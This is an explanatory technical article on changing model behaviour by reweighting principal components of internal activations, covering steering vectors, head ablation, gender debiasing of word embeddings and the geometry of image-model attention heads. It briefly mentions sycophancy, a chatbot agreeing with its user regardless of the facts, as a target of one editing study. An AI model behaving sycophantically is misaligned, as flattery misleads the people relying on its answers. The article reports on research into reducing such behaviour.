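# Editing model behaviour by reweighting principal components of internal activations

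## Principal components of activations and what it means to reweight them

Reweighting principal components can change how a trained neural network behaves without retraining it. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, the *activation* for that input, and these vectors tend to differ from input to input mostly along fairly few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds these directions, called principal components. An engineer can then shrink, remove or enlarge the part of each activation that lies along any of them while the network runs, which may change the output.

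Researchers have tried this kind of edit on gender bias in language models, image classifiers that rely on a photograph's background, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Most of these edits use the same formula with different terms substituted, though they look quite different when written out.

### Activations, heads and the residual stream

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into patches, and keeps a vector for each one that its layers update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something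 from it, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) alternate with attention layers. A feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately, while an attention layer moves information between tokens through several *attention heads* that run in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, takes a weighted average of the results across tokens (with weights that depend on the tokens), and multiplies that average by an output matrix to bring it up to the full width of the stream. Textbooks usually describe the last step as a single multiplication applied to the concatenated results from all the heads. Elhage and colleagues split the output matrix into one block per head and get the same result as a sum, so each head adds its own vector to the stream.

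The model's final vector $Y$ is therefore a sum over parts:

$$Y = X_0 + \sum_i H_i + \sum_j M_j$$

Here $X_0$ is the embedding, each $H_i$ is the contribution of one attention head, and each $M_j$ is the contribution of one feed-forward layer. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this equation. BERT, a small language model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its sum has 144 head terms.

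Most models normalise the final vector (rescale it to a standard size) before they use it, so the sum in the equation describes the actual output only after one folds that step into each term, as Basile and colleagues do. The terms also depend on one another, because changing one head inside the running model changes the input to every later layer and therefore the later terms. If someone instead changes that head's term in the written-out sum and leaves the others alone, $Y$ moves by exactly that change.

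Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate of the vector has special status, so editing coordinates one at a time makes little sense. The directions to edit have to be chosen some other way, and PCA derives them from data.

### Finding the components

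The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on $n$ inputs and record the activation at one chosen place. Stack the $n$ vectors, each of $d$ numbers, as the rows of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute the mean activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every row.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, which factors it as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal and holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$
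4. Read off the rows of $V^\top$. These are the principal components: unit vectors, all perpendicular to one another, in order of how much the activations vary along them.

The variance along component $k$ is $\sigma_k^2/n$. The component's *explained variance* is its share of the total variance, $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, which is the normalised eigenvalue in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014).

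A toy example has four activations of two numbers each: (5, 5), (−3, −1), (−0.5, 4) and (2.5, 0). Subtracting their mean, (1, 2), leaves (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−1.5, 2) and (1.5, −2). The first two lie 5 units from the origin, on opposite sides, along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The other two lie 2.5 units out, also on opposite sides, along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). These two directions are the principal components. The squared distances add up to 50 along the first and 12.5 along the second, so they explain 80% and 20% of the variance.

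Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the number of recorded inputs can limit how many principal components can be found. After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n-1$ dimensions. For example, 200 activations from a 4,096-dimensional stream yield at most 199 components with nonzero variance and provide no information about the remaining directions. A component with high variance may also have little effect on the output.

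### The edit

Let the components be the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and give each of them a weight $\lambda_k$. The edit replaces an activation $x$ by

$$x' = \mu + \Phi^\top \, \mathrm{diag}(\lambda) \, \Phi \, (x - \mu)$$

Reweighting first subtracts the mean from the activation, then multiplies the result by $\Phi$ to get its coordinate along each component. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, uses $\Phi^\top$ to turn the coordinates back into an ordinary vector, and adds the mean back. If $\Phi$ contains all $d$ components and every weight is 1, the activation stays the same, because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the identity matrix. A weight of 0 removes the activation's deviation from the mean along that component, weights between 0 and 1 shrink it, and weights above 1 amplify it. A researcher can set the weights by hand or learn them from labelled examples.

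In the toy case, a new activation $x = (4, 6)$ becomes (3, 4) after we subtract the mean (1, 2). Its coordinate along (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and along (−0.6, 0.8) it is −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.4. To halve the first component, we replace 4.8 with 2.4 and add the components back to the mean: (1, 2) + 2.4 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.08, 4.56). The table gives the result for other weights on the first component, with the second weight left at 1.

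| Weight on the first component | New coordinate | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | (4, 6) |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | (2.08, 4.56) |
| 0 | 0 | (0.16, 3.12) |
| 2 | 9.6 | (7.84, 8.88) |

In practice people often keep only the leading components, so $\Phi$ has fewer than $d$ rows. The formula then discards everything outside the kept components, even when all the weights are 1. Using $x' = x + \Phi^\top(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda) - I)\Phi(x-\mu)$ instead, where $I$ is the identity matrix, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The two formulas are equivalent when all $d$ components are kept.

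Published formulas also differ in how they treat the mean. The normal practice is to add it back after the reconstruction, as *TL-PCA* (2024) describes. The formula printed by Basile and colleagues subtracts $\mu$ without restoring it, so weights of 1 would turn (4, 6) into (3, 4). This shift is the same for every input, but it means that their "all ones" setting is not, strictly speaking, the unedited model.

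### Multiplying compared with adding

The better-known way to edit activations is to add a fixed vector $v$, called a *steering vector*. The edited activation is $x' = x + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares several ways to choose $v$. The simplest takes the average activation on texts that show some behaviour and subtracts the average on texts that show its opposite.

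ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, gives a nice example with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The vector was the average activation on Shakespearean text minus the overall average, with a strength of 150. Given an opening about a girl and a goose, the unedited model drifted into American football and the Dallas Cowboys. The steered one wrote of a maiden who "longed to dance for her fair queen".

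For any single activation, reweighting and steering can give the same result. Adding the steering vector (−1.92, −1.44) to (4, 6) gives (2.08, 4.56), the same as halving the first component. But these two edits affect other activations differently. If an activation is on the other side of the mean, with a coordinate of −4.8 along the first component, halving moves it in to −2.4, while the steering vector moves it further out, to −7.2. Reweighting doesn't move an activation that is at the mean along this component, while steering still moves it by 2.4.

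Steering shifts the activations for every input in the same direction by the same amount, whereas reweighting moves them towards or away from the mean in proportion to their distance from it. Reweighting is a natural way to make a property matter less or more. It is a less obvious way to push a model towards one end of a component, because amplifying the component moves activations on both sides of the mean further from it.

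The sign of a component does not matter for reweighting, because flipping it also flips the sign of the coordinate, and the two minus signs cancel. If (0.8, 0.6) is a principal component, (−0.8, −0.6) is an equally good one, and which of them PCA returns depends on the software. With the flipped component, the coordinate in the example becomes −4.8, half of that is −2.4, and −2.4 × (−0.8, −0.6) is again (1.92, 1.44). Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note this about their own edit in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, so they base their claims about its direction on measured behaviour.

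Anyone who uses a principal component as a steering vector must first choose its sign. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for steering, flips the component if examples that show the behaviour have a lower average projection onto it than examples that do not.

### Raw activations or paired differences

The formula does not specify which vectors go into the PCA. The simplest option is to record activations on a broad set of inputs and run PCA on them, as Basile and colleagues do with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The components then reflect whatever varies most among the inputs, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour someone wants to change. Im and Li illustrate a case where the leading component of the raw activations is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates good responses from bad ones.

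The alternative is to build pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, subtract one activation from the other, and run the analysis on the differences. Whatever the two inputs share cancels out. The resulting directions are *difference components*. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, swaps "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences and takes up to 400 differences for each head. Chen and colleagues use 200 pairs of prompts, each with one sycophantic prompt and one honest one. If the two inputs in a pair also differ in length or style, those differences also enter the analysis.

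### Centring

Subtracting the mean before computing principal components can change which directions come out. Residual-stream activations have a large mean that is present whatever the input. ojorgensen averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories separately, then looked up which tokens each average pointed to most strongly. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". When the overall mean was subtracted first, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior" and the science-fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar". The contrast is clear, though the evidence is anecdotal, as ojorgensen notes.

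Without centring, the first direction wholly or partly reflects the mean. In the toy data, the leading direction tilts from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.70, 0.72), towards the mean at (1, 2). How far it tilts depends on the size of the mean relative to the spread. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that in practice the first uncentred component was almost parallel to the mean, and *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) treats the general claim as folklore and works out when it holds.

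Centring is usually appropriate for raw activations. It is much less clear whether to centre paired differences, because centring subtracts their mean, which is the usual steering vector. This mean is the average effect of switching from one side of the pair to the other, and subtracting it leaves only how each pair deviates from that average.

Im and Li give the extreme case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector, but the first component of centred PCA is undefined because all the centred differences are zero. Uncentred PCA would return the shared direction. Most data will be less extreme. If the pairs differ along one direction but by varying amounts, centred PCA still finds the direction from that variation.

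Xu and colleagues implement two variants, "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". Despite its name, Center PCA keeps the mean difference between the members of each pair, which is the steering direction. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving half the difference and minus half the difference. These average to zero, so a later centring step has no effect. Diff PCA runs PCA on the differences themselves, and a standard PCA routine will subtract their mean.

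Jahan's description has no centring step, so the average he-to-she shift stays in the data, whereas Chen and colleagues remove it by centring their differences. They also use the mean of the differences as $\mu$ in the edit, where the general formula uses the mean of the activations. The fixed point of their edit is therefore the average difference, which may be far from any actual activation, and the edit also rescales the large common mean that ojorgensen describes.

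### One layer, one head or the whole output

Where in the network the edit happens also matters. Chen and colleagues edit the residual stream at a single layer, so the edit applies to everything the earlier parts have added, and all later layers work from the result. Jahan edits up to 20 selected heads, each with its own directions, and does not edit the other heads' outputs directly. Basile and colleagues give every head and feed-forward layer its own components and weights, and for comparison try a version that reweights only the components of the final output.

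Editing the final output requires the fewest weights, but the contributions have already merged by then. If two heads both add something along the same direction, one useful and the other misleading, a weight on the output scales both together. Separate weights for each head make it possible to damp only the misleading contribution, but there are more of them to set.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

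The crudest edit is to remove part of the network, which researchers routinely do to find out what that part contributes. *Zero ablation* sets an attention head's output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over some set of inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces zero ablation of heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little.

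Mean ablation and zero ablation are both special cases of the reweighting formula. Setting all the weights to 0 leaves $\mu$, which is mean ablation; leaving out $\mu$ as well gives zero ablation. A single direction can also be removed with or without reference to the mean. Jahan removes directions from a head's output without using the mean, by subtracting the output's full projection onto them. Applied to (4, 6) and the first toy component, this gives (−1.44, 1.92), whereas removing the component relative to the mean gives (0.16, 3.12). The two results differ by the mean's projection onto the component.

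*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the input, later layers depend on that constant, so deleting it can do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information about the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that mean-ablating the first layer's heads in a small model that predicts number sequences only raised the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on the input.

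The usual argument for mean ablation is that setting activations to zero can give later layers inputs they never receive in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive in this way, because the pruned model had to retain more of its parts to keep performing well.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found little difference between using zeros and using means. It removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, but this gap is smaller than the variation between random subsamples, which was about 6 or 7 points. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

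The ranking sometimes reverses. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from unimportant ones in pilot tests. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in convolutional image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

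## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

Before transformers became standard, most language software represented words with *word embeddings*, tables that hold one fixed vector for each word regardless of context. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn the table from which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Unlike a transformer, a plain word embedding has no further layers, so an engineer can edit the table once and distribute the edited version.

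The differences between word vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so software can solve "man is to king as woman is to *x*" by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, and showed that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to *x*" with "homemaker". To correct this, they found a direction for gender and subtracted it from most of the vocabulary, which became the first widely used edit of this kind.

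### Finding the direction

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a gender direction, but a single pair is unreliable because words have several uses. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They tested each pair on words that crowd workers had suggested as female or male by definition. They labelled a word female if it lay closer to the female member of the pair. Accuracy was 75% for Mary/John and between 84% and 93% for the other nine pairs.

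The paper describes the next step in two ways. Its main text computes the principal components of the ten differences, whereas its formal algorithm first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, as Xu and colleagues' Center PCA does. If $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, the components are then the eigenvectors of

$$C = \frac{1}{4} \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

The average step from male to female therefore stays in the data. According to a note in the code of Responsibly, an open-source toolkit that reimplements the method, the original program used the midpoint version. The first principal component is the gender direction, $g$.

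### Ten pairs have at most ten components

For the Google News embedding, Responsibly's *Demo* reports that the first component explains 60.5% of the variance, the second 12.7% and the third 9.9%. The first five together explain 92%, and all ten explain 100%.

Ten components always account for all the variance of ten difference vectors, even random ones, so the 100% has nothing to do with gender. With eleven pairs, the ten largest components must still hold at least 10/11 of the variance, or 91%. Readers therefore need to know the number of pairs to interpret a claim that ten gender components explain 93% of the variance, which would be unremarkable for eleven pairs but striking for a thousand.

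The 60.5% is better evidence, because ten perpendicular differences of equal length would give each component only 10%. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same analysis on ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws, the shares declined gradually from one component to the next. So the ten pairs do share a direction.

This direction may not hold everything the embedding encodes about gender. The analysis covers only the ten dimensions that the pairs span, so it misses any gender information in the other 290. Bolukbasi and colleagues also assume, without stating it, that gender bias forms a linear subspace. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) objects that there is no prior reason to expect this of a complex social phenomenon.

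### Neutralising and equalising

The main edit, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call neutralising, subtracts the gender component from a word vector $w$ and stretches the result back to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

In terms of the general formula, it gives $g$ a weight of 0 and leaves out the mean. Jahan's edit of attention heads uses the same subtraction.

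Words such as "mother" should keep their gender component, so someone has to decide which words should lose it. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up a list of 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective, and words such as "rabbi" and "beard" are debatable.

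A second step, equalising, makes gendered pairs symmetrical. It replaces the parts of the two vectors outside $g$ with their average, then gives the two words equal and opposite coordinates along $g$. In Responsibly's run, "she" moves from 0.469 to 0.443 and "he" from −0.362 to −0.443. "Female" and "male" start at 0.283 and 0.084, both on the female side, and end at 0.337 and −0.337. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" put "male" on the female side.

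After both steps, every neutral word is equally similar to the two words in each equalised pair, such as "he" and "she". But equalising also removes differences within a pair that have nothing to do with bias. For example, only "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities between words, but it reduced stereotypes less.

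### Direct bias must fall

To measure the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues define the *direct bias* of a set $N$ of neutral words as

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} \left|\cos(w, g)\right|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c = 1$ it is the average absolute cosine between each word and the gender direction, and at $c = 0$ any nonzero overlap counts as full bias. For 327 occupations, the value at $c = 1$ was 0.08.

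The measure reflects stereotypes that people recognise. Crowd workers rated how stereotypically female or male each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "he" and "she". But direct bias cannot test the edit, because the edit sets $w \cdot g$ to zero for the words that the measure averages over. Responsibly reports that direct bias fell from 0.073 to about 0.000000002. This fall shows only that the subtraction ran correctly, and the remainder is rounding error.

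The analogy test, which used crowd workers, looks more independent. The software searched for word pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", whose vectors differ in the same direction as those for "she" and "he". Ten workers judged each of the top 150 pairs, and a majority saw a stereotype in 19% of them before the edit and in 6% after it. Given "he is to doctor as she is to *x*", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the edited one returned "physician". The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same.

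Part of this drop also follows from the procedure. After the edit equalises "she" and "he", they differ only along $g$, and the difference between two neutral words has no component along $g$. Every pair of neutral words therefore scores zero, so "nurse" and "surgeon" can no longer appear on the list, even if the rest of their vectors are still stereotyped.

The original 19% may also be too high, because the search never pairs a word with itself and so cannot return "she is to volleyball as he is to volleyball". When Responsibly ran the arithmetic without that restriction, the nearest word to "volleyball" minus "she" plus "he" was "volleyball", with a similarity of 0.68. "Football", the stereotyped answer, came second with 0.59.

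### A test that does not use the gender direction

The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) measures bias without $g$. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced it in 2017 as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study automatic associations in people. It takes two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (male and female names, say), and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (career and family words). Each target word gets a score for how much more similar it is to the first set of attributes than to the second:

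$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The test statistic is the difference between the two target lists, and the effect size $d$ divides it by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B), \qquad d = \frac{S}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

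A permutation test then reshuffles the target words between the two lists and counts how often the reshuffled lists give an $S$ at least as large. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes the best-known WEAT finding, that career words lie closer to male names and family words closer to female ones. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), however, cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

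Removing $g$ does not always reduce the WEAT score. If "salary" and "wedding" have no component along $g$ after the edit, a name's similarity to them depends only on the name's components in other directions. Male and female names that differ in those directions can still produce a large $S$. Equalised pairs such as "he" and "she" differ only along $g$, so $S$ is exactly zero when they are the targets. The same embedding can therefore get a perfect score or a poor one, depending on the target words.

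In practice, removing the gender direction does not eliminate the bias that WEAT finds in word2vec, according to Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran three WEAT tests on the edited embedding, using names as targets because the edit already handles words like "girl" and "brother". Female and male names still differed in their association with family and career words (p = 0 to the precision given) and with arts and mathematics words (p = 0.00016). The evidence was weaker for arts and science words (p = 0.0467). The p-values do not measure how much the edit reduced these associations.

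Removing more components does not reliably reduce bias further. Direct bias is mostly in the first component, whereas the associations that WEAT detects are spread over many dimensions and do not align with the gender components. Each additional removal also distorts the relations between words a little more, and the best number of components to remove depends on the embedding and the measure of bias.

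### Gender clusters survive the removal

Gonen and Goldberg mainly object that the edit barely changes how similar most words are to one another, so words that were close together before the edit stay close. Suppose two neutral words have a similarity of 0.5 and each has a coordinate of 0.08 along $g$, the average size for occupations. Removing $g$ lowers their dot product by 0.0064, and after rescaling their similarity is 0.497.

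Large changes happen only where two words had little in common besides gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, and after their edit "receptionist" drops down the list of occupations closest to "softball". They call this kind of association *indirect bias*. They had no ground truth for it and offer only a few examples of improvement.

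Gonen and Goldberg measured the gender bias that remained after the direction was removed. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, used the original embedding to pick the 500 most female and 500 most male of the remaining words, and clustered them into two groups without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias.

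They repeated everything on GN-GloVe, an embedding that its developers had trained from scratch to collect gender information in the last coordinate, so that users could drop that coordinate.

| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
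| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the gender information remains. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Later methods guarantee that no *linear* classifier can recover an attribute, but Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, so that guarantee would not rule out their result.

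Some of these clusters arguably reflect subject matter. The most male words in the test included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the most female ones included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports terms should resemble each other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to preserve the links among words about football or fashion. A classifier will probably always be able to recover some gender information from an embedding that preserves such links.

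Gonen and Goldberg answer that the harm doesn't depend on where the clusters come from. A program that screens résumés could learn from past hiring decisions to favour words typical of men's careers, without needing the word "he". In their view, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine that association. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) still summarises this line of work as having hidden the bias instead of removing it.

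Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their embedding's scores on standard benchmarks (two word-similarity tests and one analogy test) changed by at most 0.4 points after the edit. They reasonably took this as a sign that the embedding had kept its quality. But an edit that preserves most similarities between words would also preserve most of the stereotypes in them.

### Removing the largest components of all words

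Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, removed principal components from word embeddings to improve the vectors in general rather than to remove gender. Their method uses no word pairs. It subtracts the mean vector from every word vector, runs PCA on the whole vocabulary and removes the first few components from every vector. Their rule of thumb is to remove one component per 100 dimensions. In their main tests on 300-dimensional vectors, they removed three from word2vec and two from GloVe. In the reweighting formula, the removed components get a weight of 0 and all the others a weight of 1, and the mean is not added back.

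Mu and Viswanath discard the strongest components, whereas people usually clean up data by discarding the weakest. They justify this by what the strongest components contain. All the word vectors share a mean that is between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector, and after it is subtracted, a few directions still have much more variance than the rest. The first two components largely encode how often a word occurs, which has little to do with what it means.

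None of these components has any particular connection with gender. Gender was the top component for Bolukbasi and colleagues only because they used differences between paired words, which cancel much of the common vector. Mu and Viswanath use the same cancellation to explain why their edit raised accuracy on analogies by only 0.4%, since analogies already rely on differences.

The gains were larger elsewhere. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose by an average of 1.7 points over seven datasets. Word2vec improved by 3 to 10 points on three datasets that test sorting words into categories such as animals and places, while GloVe improved on one and stayed the same on two. Scores for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing rose by an average of 4% over 21 datasets, and text classifiers did better in 34 of 40 comparisons. Human ratings and category labels do not depend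 on the removed components, so these scores, unlike direct bias, could also have fallen. GloVe's score did fall on the oldest similarity dataset, from 77.0 to 74.4.

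## What the components of attention heads in image models encode, and how stable they are across datasets

Mu and Viswanath found that the leading principal components of a word embedding mostly encode word frequency. Image transformers are harder to summarize because each attention head has its own principal components, and a large model has hundreds of heads. A component could encode seasons, digits or nothing a person could name. Before reweighting these components, an engineer needs to know how many matter, what they encode, and whether components computed on one collection of images still hold for another.

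Before designing their edit, Basile and colleagues studied what the components of attention heads encode and how stable they are across datasets. Maiorca, one of the paper's two lead authors, restates the analysis with some corrections in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026).

### How many dimensions a head uses

Basile and colleagues ran 80,000 ImageNet photographs through five image models and recorded the output of every attention head. OpenAI's CLIP, its open reproduction OpenCLIP, and BLIP were trained on images with captions, ViT on labelled images, and DINOv2 on images alone. All five use the ViT-Large architecture, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. Each head works internally with 64 numbers per token, so its output can vary in at most 64 directions.

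A head may use far fewer than 64 dimensions. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of activations is the smallest number of variables that describes them adequately. If the activations lie on a flat surface, PCA can be used to find this number, and Basile and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance. If the surface is curved, PCA gives too high a number. For example, points on a circle can be described by one variable, the angle, but PCA needs two components.

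They therefore also used TwoNN, a method for curved data that Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. It uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so with a large $d$ the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first, then

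$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}(\ln \mu)}$$

In one dimension, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour at least twice as far away as their nearest, but in ten dimensions the median ratio is only 1.07.

The TwoNN estimate and the PCA count were close in the early layers, which suggests that the activations there lie on nearly flat surfaces. They then diverged, as the TwoNN estimate rose through the first half of the network and fell towards the end, while the PCA count kept rising. The first component explained about 50% of a head's variance in early layers and about 10% in late ones. Maiorca reports the same pattern in all five models and concludes that the activations of later heads lie on more curved surfaces.

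Clustering by class could also explain why the PCA and TwoNN estimates diverge, even without a curved surface. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and the late layers of a good image model tend to separate them. If the images of each class form a small cluster that a few variables can describe, and the cluster centres lie in many different directions, then PCA counts all of those directions, while TwoNN measures only the dimension within each cluster.

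Calling the heads "low-dimensional" is also a slight exaggeration. One version of the edit keeps just enough components to explain 90% of each head's variance and has one weight per component. In OpenCLIP this comes to 13,200 weights, or about 34 of the 64 possible components per head. The same calculation for BLIP gives about 22 per head.

### Describing a component in words

In CLIP, text can be used to interpret an attention head's principal components. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so images and text share one space. Each head's contribution to the image vector also lies in that space, so one can search for phrases whose vectors point in the same direction as a component.

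Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt introduced TextSpan in 2024 to describe what an attention head encodes. It starts with the head's outputs on many images and a long list of candidate descriptions. It picks the description along which the outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs, and repeats the search on what remains. This produces a short list of phrases for the whole head.

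Maiorca notes that TextSpan closely resembles a family of older signal-processing algorithms. *Matching pursuit* approximates a vector using a few entries from a fixed dictionary. It finds the best match, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder. *Orthogonal* matching pursuit also refits the coefficients of all the chosen entries at every step. A *simultaneous* version picks one shared set of entries for many vectors, which is nearly what TextSpan does with a head's outputs.

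Basile and colleagues suspected that TextSpan was mostly describing the first principal component. To check, they took the 64 heads in OpenCLIP's last four layers and ran orthogonal matching pursuit on each head's first component alone. Both methods chose five descriptions per head from the same dictionary. The agreement score was

$$Z = \frac{\left|\operatorname{sim} - \mu\right|}{\sigma}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between TextSpan's choices and the dictionary as a whole.

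Head 8 of layer 22 scored almost 5, and its two lists were extremely similar. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 23 is the last.) The two lists for head 8 of layer 20 shared only some broad themes. Maiorca concludes that the first component captures nearly all of the specialised meaning of some heads, while in other heads it is spread over several components.

The first half of that conclusion seems stronger than the test allows. TextSpan starts with the description along which the outputs vary most, and the first component is the direction of greatest variance, so both methods will probably start in the same place if the dictionary has a phrase close to that direction. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the other components, which hold around 90% of the variance in a late head, are unimportant. The disagreements are more useful in practice. In a head like the one in layer 20, an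 engineer who labelled and reweighted only the first component would miss much of what the head encodes.

### Scoring the match between two sets of components

A head's components computed on ImageNet will differ somewhat from those computed on pictures of handwritten digits. The classical way to compare the two sets is to measure the *principal angles* between their spans. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one span and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own span. If all the angles are zero, one span contains the other.

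This comparison cannot distinguish between two complete sets of components from the same head. The head's output matrix restricts its output to the same 64 dimensions whatever the images show, so both sets have the same span and every angle is zero. Basile and colleagues instead compare individual components, giving more weight to those with more variance, using a measure called *normalised spectral cosine similarity*.

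1. Take the components $u_i$ from one dataset and $v_j$ from the other, with weights $w_{1,i}$ and $w_{2,j}$ such as their singular values.
2. Find the pair with the highest cosine, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining components.
3. Multiply the cosine of each pair by both of its weights. For the $r$-th pair this gives $s_r = (u_{i_r} \cdot v_{j_r})\, w_{1,i_r} w_{2,j_r}$.
4. Combine the results, with the weights in the denominator in descending order:

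$$\operatorname{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r s_r^2}{\sum_r (w_{1,r}\, w_{2,r})^2}}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. The two datasets need not contain matching images, or even the same number of images.

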